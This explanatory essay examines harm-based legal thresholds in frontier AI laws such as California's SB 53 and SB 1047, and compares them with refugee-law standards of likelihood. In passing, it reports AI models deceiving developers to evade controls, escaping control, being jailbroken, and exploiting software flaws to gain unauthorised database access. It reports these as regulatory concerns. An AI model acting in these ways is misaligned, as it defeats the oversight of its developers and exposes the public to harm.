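# Thresholds for Frontier AI Rules Based on Anticipated Harm

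## What a forward-looking threshold is and which AI laws use one

A forward-looking threshold is a legal test that triggers a duty based on harm that lawmakers expect or fear, rather than harm that has already occurred. Much of injury law instead applies after someone is hurt, when a court or an agency decides who is responsible. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that set forward-looking thresholds for companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. Lawmakers fear that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack on its own, or escape its developer's control.

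California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) contains both kinds of duty. If a developer loses control of a model and somebody dies as a result, the developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws. A company with very large revenues must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk when it begins a training run that it intends to take past a size fixed in the statute. This second duty applies even though nobody has been harmed and the finished model may prove harmless.

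California's incident reporting under SB 53 is partly forward-looking, because it can require a report even when no one has been injured. A developer must report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Terms from AI development

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers usually identify these models by the amount of computation used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. During training, software uses a vast number of these operations to adjust the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output for a given input. California, New York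 and Illinois set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), and the EU sets its threshold at a tenth of that.

Two models trained with the same total compute can differ considerably in what they can do, so developers and outside testers run capability evaluations. They give the model tasks that could cause harm if someone malicious requested them, such as finding a flaw in software and using it to break in, and record how far the model gets. Before testing, a developer can also set a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability that will call for stronger safeguards.

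A safety framework is a published document in which a developer explains how it identifies and manages severe risks from its models, including its capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them. SB 53's term is "frontier AI framework". In the Act's findings, California's legislators acknowledged that the major developers already published such documents voluntarily, but found that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. Much of SB 53 makes this practice mandatory.

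### The five parts of a threshold

Any forward-looking threshold has five parts, whether it concerns AI or something much more ordinary. Take a campsite beside a river, and a local council that wants to keep campers safe from floods. To write a rule, the council has to settle:

1. The harm feared. Here it is campers drowning in the lower field at night. A wet car park does not count, and the council should probably write that down.
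2. How likely the harm must be. Lawyers can express this likelihood standard in words or as a number: "a real chance" of a flood, say, or "more likely than not". When the harm is drowning, most people would want the field empty well before a flood became more likely than not.
3. The trigger, meaning the observable fact that brings the duty into force. The council picks a reading of three metres on the gauge at the bridge.
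4. The evidence, and who must supply it. The river authority reads the gauge and publishes the figure. If the site owner disputes the figure, somebody also has to decide how sure the council must be that it is right, which is the standard of proof.
5. The duty that follows. The owner clears the lower field until the water drops.

The likelihood standard, which concerns future harm, is easy to confuse with the standard of proof, which concerns present facts. The council can be certain that the gauge read three metres while putting the chance of a flood at only one in ten. A rule can therefore set a high bar for one standard and a low bar for the other.

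The gauge is also an example of a proxy, a trigger that is easy to measure and stands in for the danger itself. A proxy can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The river may stand above three metres all night and stay within its banks, or a sudden release from an upstream dam may flood the field while the gauge still reads two and a half.

SB 53 has all five parts, spread across different sections of the Act. The harm is mass casualties or very costly property damage, arising in one of a few listed ways. The risk of that harm must be "foreseeable and material", but the Act sets no numerical probability. It calls a risk that meets these conditions a "catastrophic risk". The trigger is the amount of computation used in training, and the heavier duties also depend on annual revenue. The duties are mostly to write documents, publish them and report to the state.

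The evidence comes almost entirely from the developer, which counts its own operations, assesses its own models and summarises the results for the public and the Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends this arrangement because the companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Under this approach, developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check their claims. How well this works will depend on those checks, and the report acknowledges that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

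Illinois has gone further on this point. Under the bill text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, from 2028 a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year and give the auditor access to unredacted versions of what it publishes. The audit covers compliance, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had done everything the Act requires without settling whether its model was dangerous.

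### Who makes the forecast, and when

Every such threshold depends on someone's prediction. The legislature can make the prediction once and write a proxy for it into the law. Our council did this when it chose three metres, so on the night itself the owner only has to look at the gauge. Alternatively, the law can leave the prediction to someone who judges each case as it arises. The council could employ a warden who studies the weather and the river and then decides whether to clear the field. Refugee law works largely this way, since an official or judge has to predict what would happen to a particular person on return to a particular country.

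A fixed proxy is attractive to developers because they can work out before training starts whether the law will apply. California's legislators evidently cared about this. The state's Department of Technology reviews the Act's definitions each year and must consider whether developers can determine their status under the Act early and simply, and whether outsiders can verify it.

The drawback is that the legislature's forecast stays fixed while the technology changes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose latest models at the time fell below California's computation threshold. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation nevertheless indicated that they were far easier to hijack or "jailbreak" (talk out of their safeguards) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is decent evidence that a computation threshold misses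 some risky models, but weaker evidence that it misses potentially catastrophic ones, because a model with poor safeguards may still be unable to do very great harm.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports that some observers expect a "regulatory cliff", with developers keeping a training run just under the computation limit or arranging their business so that revenue stays below the cut-off. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado argues that the computation figures never had a strong technical basis and that Congress should commission a definition based on capabilities. California's legislators seem to have seen at least part of the problem. They wrote in the law's findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need further legislation.

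Forecasting case by case avoids some of this because the person deciding can look at the actual model. But two careful people may reach different answers from the same test results. A developer judging its own model has a financial stake in the outcome, while an official has less of a stake but usually knows less. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress, would give the decision to an official in emergencies. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a developer's work on a model after finding that the work "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The Secretary would have to make a prediction and defend it, because no measurement would settle the question.

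SB 53 uses both methods. Computation and revenue determine which developers must comply, and they reflect the legislature's forecast about which companies to watch. The large developers among them must describe how they assess whether a model has capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk," what they will do about that risk, and how the assessment affects their decisions to release the model or use it extensively inside the company. The law therefore leaves the forecast about each model to the company that built it.

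Unlike the other parts of this scheme, the revenue cut-off reflects a judgment about who can bear the cost of compliance, not a forecast of danger. The Act's findings refer to avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. A company's revenue doesn't change how dangerous its model is.

The results of a company's risk assessments also do not affect whether SB 53 covers it. A company that finds no catastrophic risk is still covered if its model is above the computation threshold, while one whose models all fall below the threshold is not, however bad its test results. Even a developer already covered because of a larger model need not report critical safety incidents involving its smaller ones, although California encourages it to do so. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, training computation above the EU's threshold creates only a rebuttable presumption (a legal conclusion that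 follows automatically from one fact unless the affected party disproves it) that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. As Maldonado explains, the developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model's capabilities fall short of those of the most advanced models.

SB 53 covers a developer from the start of training, but many of its duties don't apply until the developer releases the model. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required developers to put safety protocols, cybersecurity protections and a means of full shutdown in place before training began, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and the legislature passed the narrower SB 53 the following year.

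### The laws and their dates

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Signed September 2025; in force January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed, not yet in force | Signed December 2025; amended March 2026; takes effect January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, not yet in force | Signed July 2026; first duties January 2027; safety frameworks and audits January 2028 |
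| EU AI Act | In force | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three American statutes as following a single regulatory template, with the same computation threshold and a virtually identical definition of catastrophic risk, and calls the result a de facto national standard. When Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act (for Responsible AI Safety and Education), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and three months later she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts. Descriptions of the RAISE Act from before March 2026 are therefore often wrong about its current contents.

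These laws are too new to support many claims about their results. California's Act has been in force for less than a year, and the EU has had its enforcement powers for about four months. New York is still preparing. It has opened the portal through which large developers will register, and its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The Illinois audits are more than a year away, and they are the part of the American template most likely to produce evidence from someone other than the developer.

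The United States still had no binding federal statute on frontier AI as of 2 December 2026. On that date, Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that two of the three speakers on a Washington panel doubted Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

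## Deciding whether to act before harm occurs

A precaution costs money even if the harm would never have happened, so a legislature has to weigh a fairly certain cost now against an uncertain loss later. The simplest method is to multiply the loss by its probability to get the expected loss, then work out how much of that the precaution would remove.

### A simple decision rule

Let C be the cost of the precaution and L the size of the feared loss. Let e be the fraction of the expected loss that the precaution averts, whether by making the harm less likely or by making it smaller. If the harm has probability p without the precaution, the precaution saves p × e × L on average. It is worth taking when this is more than C, which means when

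p > C / (eL)

In a hypothetical case, a safety duty costs developers $50 million and halves the expected loss (e = 0.5). If the feared loss is $1 billion, the duty is worth imposing once the harm is more than 10% likely. If the loss is $100 billion, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Both probabilities are far below "more likely than not". Some courts in other fields also weigh probability against severity.

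It is easy to argue about p and L and forget e. A duty that averts only a twentieth of the loss needs a much stronger forecast behind it:

| Assumed loss | Probability needed if the duty averts half | Probability needed if it averts a twentieth |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10% | Never worth it |
| $100 billion | 0.1% | 1% |

The weaker duty is not justified for the $1 billion loss because, even if the harm were certain, the duty would save only $50 million, which is no more than it costs.

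The rule also treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $100 billion as no worse than losing $100 million for sure. Most people would pay extra to avoid ruin, so the sensible threshold for the largest harms is probably even lower.

### Waiting for better information

The examples so far have assumed that the legislature must act now or never. Usually it can wait, and that can change whether it should act now. Suppose the legislature is considering the same $50 million duty, and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case the harm will occur unless someone prevents it. Suppose also that everyone will know in a year whether the danger is real. Under the simple rule, the legislature should act now for either size of loss, because 20% is above both thresholds.

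A legislature that waits a year saves the $50 million if the danger turns out not to be real. The chance of that is four in five, so waiting saves $40 million on average. But the harm may occur during that year, with no precaution in place. If a real danger has a one-in-ten chance of causing harm that year, the overall chance of harm during the wait is 2%.

If a $1 billion loss occurs before the legislature acts, waiting will have cost $450 million, which is the $500 million the duty would have averted minus the $50 million it would have cost. At a 2% chance, that is an expected cost of only $9 million, so the legislature should wait. With a $100 billion loss, the same 2% chance gives an expected cost of about $1 billion, so the legislature should act at once.

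Early action makes most sense when the harm would be permanent and the precaution could be reversed. If people can repair the damage, acting late does less harm, because the loss is closer to the cost of the repair. But nobody can reverse a death, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights after strangers have downloaded them. Some precautions are also hard to reverse. A legislature can repeal a pointless reporting duty and end its cost, but a research programme that it halted may have moved abroad for good.

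Waiting also helps only if the information arrives within the year. Otherwise, the legislature has taken the 2% risk for no benefit.

### Whether anyone knows the probability

All of this arithmetic requires a value for p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that no available estimate of p for human extinction is reliable enough for governments to use.

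They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, but AI has never caused an extinction and no other event is similar enough for comparison. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids using the known frequency of small ones. No comparable theory describes technological progress or how well people will govern it. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates vary enormously.

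Their main evidence is a months-long forecasting tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction in other fields, was 0.38%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave figures indistinguishable from zero on the published graph.

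Track records also cannot show whether a forecaster's estimates of very rare dangers are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that detecting her error reliably would take roughly a hundred million forecasts with one standard scoring method, and far more with another. A forecaster could therefore overstate very rare dangers by a factor of a thousand and still have an excellent track record.

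They also argue that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore oppose restrictions on AI development and favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replied that this principle would rule out many existing laws, since governments already regulate climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. He also thinks extinction is easier to estimate than his opponents believe, because a forecaster can break it into steps that have precedents, estimate the probability of each, and multiply the results. The steps are the development of AI more capable than people, its failure to share human goals, and the extinction of a species displaced by a more capable one.

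The first half of this reply is strong, but the second is weaker. If a forecaster can say only that each of the three steps has a probability between 10% and 50%, multiplying them gives a range of 0.1% to 12.5%, which is about as wide as the disagreement it was meant to resolve. Tokson also relies on a survey in which most AI experts put the risk of extinction, or something equivalent, at 10% or more. The AI experts in the tournament gave a median estimate of 3%, so the answer seems to depend heavily on who is asked and how.

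Tokson recommends "maximin", or choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. This avoids the need for a probability, but it would also require a regulator to reject a heart drug with a 0.001% chance of a serious hidden defect, even if the drug will probably save thousands of lives. That example comes from *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022), published two years earlier. Maximin's recommendation for AI is also unclear, since AI might cure terrible diseases as well as cause a disaster, and no available policy eliminates the worst outcome.

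Phillips-Robins makes a better argument against the sceptics, which is that policymakers cannot avoid using probabilities. Doing nothing is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the danger is small enough. Under the decision rule, a government that rejects a duty that costs $50 million and could halve a $100 billion loss is acting as though the probability of that loss were below 0.1%. That estimate may be right, but the government has still made one. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise estimate the likelihood of an unprecedented event when they predict that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk.

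They would presumably answer that the burden of proof is unequal, since they hold that people who want to restrict others must justify their numbers first. That is a respectable view about government, but someone can share all their doubts about forecasting without accepting it.

Phillips-Robins doesn't fully trust the arithmetic either. He worries about what he calls fanaticism, where a tiny probability of an enormous loss overrides everything else. He cites a "minimum estimate" of $600 trillion for the cost of human extinction. With that figure, the decision rule makes our $50 million duty worthwhile at a probability of about one in six million, which no one could hope to estimate. He also warns about losses with a "fat tail", where extreme outcomes are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. Two climate models can both give a 5% chance of more than five degrees of warming, yet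 one gives almost no chance of exceeding six degrees while the other gives more than a 1% chance of exceeding ten. He advises agencies to start with the numbers and then require a convincing case in words as well.

How much the objection matters depends on how burdensome the precaution is, because an unreliable estimate is a problem when the plausible range includes the risk level at which the precaution becomes worthwhile. A ban on training large models might well be worthwhile only if the risk exceeds 5%, and experts whose estimates range from 0.25% to 12% give a legislature very little help in deciding whether to adopt one. A light duty that is worthwhile at a 0.1% risk would be justified anywhere in that range, though not on the view of the superforecasters who put the risk near zero.

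The objection also concerns extinction, whereas California's SB 1047 set its threshold at much smaller disasters: mass casualties or $500 million of damage, by routes that included cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Unlike human extinction, cyberattacks have happened before, though past attacks are an imperfect guide to future ones.

### Duties that produce evidence

Legislators who accept that the probability of harm is uncertain still have to decide when to act. In their Carnegie report, Ziosi, Phillips-Robins and their coauthors call this an "evidence dilemma". AI changes so quickly that an early law may lock in measures that don't work, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. They favor laws that make developers produce evidence, which legislators can then use to write better rules, and they see SB 53 as one.

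In the waiting example, waiting was worth $40 million only because the government was certain to learn within the year whether the danger was real. It has no such guarantee with AI, where developers may keep the most informative test results to themselves. A duty to test models, publish the results and report accidents makes it more likely that the government will learn something from a year of waiting, and it costs far less than a ban. It is also close to the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor say they would accept, since knowing what models can do is useful even if the catastrophic risk turns out to be negligible.

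However, such a duty prevents little on its own. A published test result doesn't stop a cyberattack unless someone acts on it, and a legislature may take years to respond. Ziosi and colleagues say that models have already found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases, and they expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. If they are right, gathering evidence may not be enough for long. They describe SB 53 as a first step and say that California still has to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

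### Liability after the event

A legislature could instead leave the forecast to developers and make them pay for any catastrophe they help to cause. A company that expects to pay has a reason to estimate the danger itself and take whatever precautions are worth their cost. Anthropic (2024) argued for this approach in a July 2024 letter about SB 1047. It said that developers have specialised knowledge and can change their methods as they learn, while the state might be wrong about which measures work (a worry about e in the decision rule). As a developer, Anthropic would have benefited from lighter regulation, but its point is fair in a field with few settled methods.

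Anthropic also proposed that a developer share liability for a catastrophe somebody else caused with its model if the developer's safety framework fell short of good practice in a way that materially contributed to it. Anthropic wrote that courts would rightly not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist's use of a laptop, but that a developer can in principle train its model to refuse to help.

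Liability should work reasonably well when a court can trace the harm to a developer and the developer can afford to pay. A loss of $500 million would hurt a company with revenues in the billions without bankrupting it, so it has good reason to spend money to avoid such a loss.

Liability works much less well when the loss is larger than the developer's assets. Suppose a developer has $10 billion and its model could cause $100 billion of damage. A $50 million precaution would halve the chance of disaster. Because the company can lose only $10 billion, the precaution is worth buying from its point of view only if the disaster is more than 1% likely. When the full $100 billion is counted, the threshold is 0.1%. Between those two figures, the company saves money by skipping a precaution it ought to take. If the precaution instead reduces the damage from $100 billion to $50 billion, liability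 gives the company no reason to buy it, because either sum would bankrupt it.

SB 1047 had a partial remedy. It directed courts to look past corporate structures that would obstruct recovery, if a developer had set them up deliberately and unreasonably to avoid liability. That could reach money held by an affiliate, but it wouldn't help if the developer and its affiliates didn't have enough money between them. Insurance could make more money available, and in a second letter, to Governor Newsom in August, Anthropic (2024) listed the regulation of insurance among the possible incentives. But an insurer needs an estimate of p to set a premium.

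Courts also cannot repair some harms. They can award money to the survivors of an engineered epidemic, but they cannot bring back the dead, and after a sufficiently bad disaster there may be no functioning court to hear the case. Anthropic's July letter said that honest sceptics of catastrophic risk could decline to take precautions "at their own peril", but most of the harm would fall on other people.

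### SB 1047 as a test

California debated this choice for most of 2024. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill initially gave the state strong powers to act before any harm occurred. Under the March version, as the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) described it, a developer had to decide before training whether it could reasonably rule out that its model would have a hazardous capability. If it claimed it could, it had to certify this under penalty of perjury to a new state body, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise, it had to adopt a set of safeguards and could not begin training while an unreasonable risk of catastrophe remained. The state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones.

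The certificate required developers to make a sworn forecast about a model that didn't yet exist. By June, legislators had replaced it with a written protocol giving "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) argued that the duties were not onerous, because they covered only models that took more than $100 million of computing to train and the risk assessments resembled what developers already claimed to do.

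In its July letter, Anthropic opposed the bill in that form. It objected mainly to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning penalties or orders against a developer before its model has caused the harm the law aims to prevent. Anthropic cited its own experience as a warning. Its leaders had spent months drafting a safety framework, and they found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. Anthropic argued that if the state enforced detailed standards now, it might lock the whole industry into poor practices. Although it was the main critic of pre-harm enforcement, the company still accepted it in cases where a developer failed to publish or follow a framework, made false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk.

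Legislators addressed many of these objections in August. They removed the criminal penalties for perjury, abolished the Frontier Model Division and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from injury law, according to Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). Wiener said the changes took Anthropic's concerns into account, the Los Angeles Times (2024) reported.

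The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses at the end of August, was a compromise between acting before harm and acting after it. Developers still had duties before training, and they could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling a catastrophe. But the main financial penalty applied only where a violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, a first penalty could not exceed $10 million, although a court could award damages as well. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an order against a developer, even if no harm had occurred.

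Anthropic said this last power could lead to overreach. Even so, it told Newsom in August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain. It thought serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His veto message (Newsom, 2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public, and rejected the claim that there was no problem to solve. He objected to the bill's design. It selected models by their cost and computation, he argued, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so it could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it took no account of whether a system was being used in a high-risk setting. He wanted a law based on an empirical analysis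 of where AI systems and their capabilities were heading.

His point about small models is sound, but it supports covering more models, and vetoing the bill left all of them uncovered. His point about high-risk settings would suit a law on software that makes decisions about people's jobs or loans, but it fits less well with a bill about weapons and cyberattacks, where a model's abilities may matter more than the setting its developer intended. His demand for evidence was reasonable, but SB 1047 would itself have produced some through test records, incident reports and annual audits.

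### Which positions have changed

Newsom's position changed most on computation. He vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, another Wiener bill with the same computation threshold. This reversal is easier to defend than it looks, because SB 53 doesn't ban the release of dangerous models. If computation, a crude proxy for risk, catches a harmless model, the developer has to produce some documents it might not otherwise have written. Under SB 1047, a mistaken judgment about risk could have kept a product off the market. SB 53 is also closer to the "trust but verify" approach favoured by the expert group Newsom convened after the veto.

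Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and its announcement praised the bill's disclosure requirements and contrasted them with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." Anthropic's view of enforcement had changed less than its move from opposing a bill to backing one suggests, since in its July 2024 letter it had already accepted penalties for failing to publish a safety framework or lying about it. In 2026 it drafted its own federal bill.

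Anthropic also suggested that its objection to detailed rules might be temporary. In August 2024 it told Newsom that such rules might make more sense once developers had established better practices, perhaps in as little as two to three years. The two-year mark was reached in August 2026.

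## How refugee law decides that a feared harm is likely enough

Refugee law has used a threshold based on future harm for more than seventy years. The 1951 Refugee Convention, which most countries have joined, defines a refugee as someone outside their own country who has a well-founded fear of persecution there because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a "particular social group". People displaced by drought or rising seas usually fall outside this definition.

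The Convention has to cover future persecution because protecting people only after they had been persecuted would often be too late. Lord Justice Sedley, one of three judges in the English Court of Appeal case *Nalliah Karanakaran v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2000), gave the example of Jews who fled Nazi Germany just in time. A rule that required past harm would have excluded them. He added that some people who have suffered appalling persecution may not qualify, because eligibility depends on what would happen if they went back.

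### Fear and the facts behind it

According to the Refugee Law Reader, an online syllabus, many countries require an applicant to show both that they are afraid and that the facts make their fear well founded, while lawyers still debate whether only the danger should count. Requiring applicants to be afraid could exclude a small child or an unusually brave adult who is in as much danger as anyone else.

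The opposite problem is a person who is frightened but safe. Six Tamils from Sri Lanka claimed asylum in Britain in 1987, and the Home Secretary refused them because he saw no real risk of persecution. The Court of Appeal overturned his decisions. The judges thought a fear was well founded if a person of reasonable courage in the applicant's position would have felt it, even if it later proved mistaken. They compared the applicants to a bank cashier facing a masked man with a revolver. They thought the cashier's fear was well founded even if the revolver turned out to be a water pistol.

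The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that ruling in *R v. Secretary of State for the Home Department, Ex parte Sivakumaran* (1987). Lord Keith replied that once the cashier learned the gun was a toy, any remaining fear would have no foundation. An asylum applicant's situation also differs from the cashier's because the danger lies in a possible return. Officials can judge that danger only by examining conditions in the country the applicant would return to, including facts the applicant doesn't know.

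The UN High Commissioner for Refugees proposed, as a compromise, that officials establish the true facts and then ask whether fear was a reasonable response to them. Lord Goff found this artificial because officials would have to imagine an applicant who knew everything they knew and then judge that person's fear. He also thought the two approaches would usually give the same answer. Once officials can use everything they know about a country, most of the argument is about how likely persecution must be.

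### One chance in ten

The best-known answer comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Immigration and Naturalization Service v. Cardoza-Fonseca* (1987). Cardoza-Fonseca had come to the United States from Nicaragua as a visitor in 1979 and overstayed her visa. She had never been politically active, but her brother, who had fled with her, had been tortured and imprisoned for his political activities. She believed that Nicaragua's Sandinista government knew they had left together. She said that if she returned, its officials would question her about him, discover that she opposed them too, and torture her.

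She asked for asylum, which would let her stay and could lead to permanent residence, and for withholding of deportation, which would only stop the government from sending her to Nicaragua. The immigration judge applied the same test to both requests and rejected them because she had not shown a "clear probability of persecution". The Board of Immigration Appeals agreed and called the fears she based on her brother's history "mere speculation", according to a U.S. Department of Justice brief in the case.

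That test was correct for withholding, as the U.S. Supreme Court had unanimously confirmed in *INS v. Stevic* (1984). The statute prevented deportation if a person's life or freedom "would be threatened", and the justices pointed out that Congress had not written "might" or "could". An applicant therefore had to show that persecution was more likely than not.

Six of the nine justices rejected the government's argument that asylum required the same likelihood. Justice Stevens, writing for five of the six, said that a person can have a well-founded fear of an event with less than a 50% chance of happening. He used the legal scholar Atle Grahl-Madsen's example of a country where the authorities kill every tenth adult man or send him to a remote labour camp. Anyone who escaped would plainly have good reason to fear going back.

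Stevens later wrote that a person could have a well-founded fear of being shot or tortured even if the chance was only 10%, but he did not make 10% the legal minimum. The U.S. Supreme Court endorsed "reasonable possibility" as a moderate reading of "well-founded fear" and left officials to develop the details of the test case by case.

The government objected that it would be odd for asylum, the more valuable protection, to require a lower likelihood of harm than withholding. Stevens answered that the Attorney General may refuse asylum to a person who meets its test, but must grant withholding to a person who meets the higher one. In one earlier case, the Board had found a man eligible for both and given him only withholding. Congress renumbered the withholding provision in 1996, and lawyers now call it withholding of removal, but the two tests still differ.

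Justice Powell dissented, joined by Chief Justice Rehnquist and Justice White. He said the majority had attacked a position the Board did not hold, because it had never asked asylum applicants for a 51% risk. In a 1985 case, the Board had instead asked for four facts:

- The applicant has a belief or characteristic that a persecutor wants to overcome by punishment.
- The persecutor knows about it, or could easily find out.
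- The persecutor is able to punish the applicant.
- The persecutor is inclined to do so.

In the Board's experience, evidence that persecution was "likely" nearly always showed that it was "more likely than not." Powell dismissed the tenth-man example because governments rarely persecute a fixed proportion of people. He also believed the Board had applied the lower test to Cardoza-Fonseca and that she had failed it. Her parents, two sisters and other relatives still lived in Nicaragua, and she had not shown that the government had harmed any of them.

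The choice of test can matter even though, as Powell rightly said, asylum evidence seldom produces a percentage. An official deciding a doubtful case has a reason to refuse it if the test is a "clear probability" and to accept it if the test is only a "reasonable possibility". Powell relied on the Board's experience rather than a count of cases, so his opinion doesn't establish how many doubtful cases there are.

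### The cost of each mistake

The House of Lords chose a similar standard nine months later. Lord Keith held that an applicant must show "a reasonable degree of likelihood" of persecution. He relied on a 1971 extradition case in which Lord Diplock had compared the consequences of wrongly returning a fugitive with those of wrongly refusing to. Diplock said the first error was so serious that a court could refuse return even if the feared harm was not "more likely than not". He saw no significant difference between "a reasonable chance", "substantial grounds for thinking" and "a serious possibility".

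The comparison can be written as a formula. Let R be the harm done by returning someone who is then persecuted, and G the cost of sheltering someone who would have been safe. If the probability of persecution is p, returning the person has an expected cost of p × R, and sheltering them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × G. Sheltering is the better choice when

p > G / (G + R)

A threshold of 10% implies that a wrongful return is nine times as bad as unnecessary shelter. A threshold of 50% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, which is hard to believe when one of them leads to torture. No judge in these cases did this calculation, but it follows from Diplock's reasoning. The calculation is equivalent to the earlier decision rule for a precaution that removes the whole danger, provided R is the loss from the harm minus the burden of the precaution.

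The six Tamils lost their case even under this low standard. The Home Secretary had decided that the Sri Lankan army was searching for militants and was not persecuting Tamils as such, and the Tamils' lawyers did not dispute this. The Lords accepted his conclusion that there was no real risk of persecution for a reason covered by the Convention.

British and American judges also disagreed about what should follow when someone meets the low standard. Article 33 of the Convention forbids a state to return a refugee to a place where their life or freedom would be threatened. The U.S. Supreme Court read this as a further test, so that a person could be a refugee and still fail to show a sufficient threat. Lord Goff read it as protecting everyone who qualifies as a refugee. In Britain, a reasonable likelihood of harm creates a duty not to return the person, but in America it only makes them eligible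 for a discretionary decision. The treaty did not clearly require the American pairing of a low standard with a discretionary power.

The European Court of Human Rights derived a comparable test from Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment. In *Soering v. United Kingdom* (1989), Britain planned to extradite a young German to Virginia on murder charges that could have put him on death row for years. The judges held that a state must not send a person to another country if there are "substantial grounds" for believing they face a "real risk" of such treatment there. "Substantial grounds" describes the evidence needed, and "real risk" describes the likelihood of harm.

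In *Saadi v. Italy* (2008), judges considered whether that standard should rise when the person is dangerous. Italy wanted to deport a Tunisian man suspected of involvement in terrorism. The British government, which had joined the case, argued that states should be able to weigh the threat a person posed against the risk to him, or at least require proof that ill-treatment was more likely than not. The judges rejected both arguments because the ban on torture has no exceptions and a man's dangerousness does not make him less likely to be tortured. Diplock's comparison can set the general standard, but under *Saadi* a government cannot repeat that comparison for each person it wants to deport.

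Some of the Tamils who lost in London took their case to the European Court of Human Rights in *Vilvarajah v. United Kingdom* (1991). Britain had already sent them back to Sri Lanka, where several said they had suffered ill-treatment. The court ruled against them. It considered what Britain had known, or should have known, when it removed them, and held that a mere possibility of ill-treatment was not enough. A government's forecast can therefore be lawful even if it turns out to be wrong. The UK Supreme Court later quoted the "real risk" test from *Vilvarajah* in *MA (Somalia) and Others v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2010).

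### Proving what may happen

Decision-makers usually begin with evidence about the country. In the Tamils' case, the Home Secretary used press articles, journals, Amnesty International publications, Foreign Office information and reports of recent ministerial visits. Nalliah Karanakaran, another Tamil, submitted opinions from four academics who had studied Sri Lanka. One reported that the authorities had detained about 5,000 Tamils in Colombo, the capital, in a single week of March 1998. Another thought there was a "serious possibility" that Karanakaran would come to harm in the city. The appeal tribunal dismissed most of this evidence as pure speculation.

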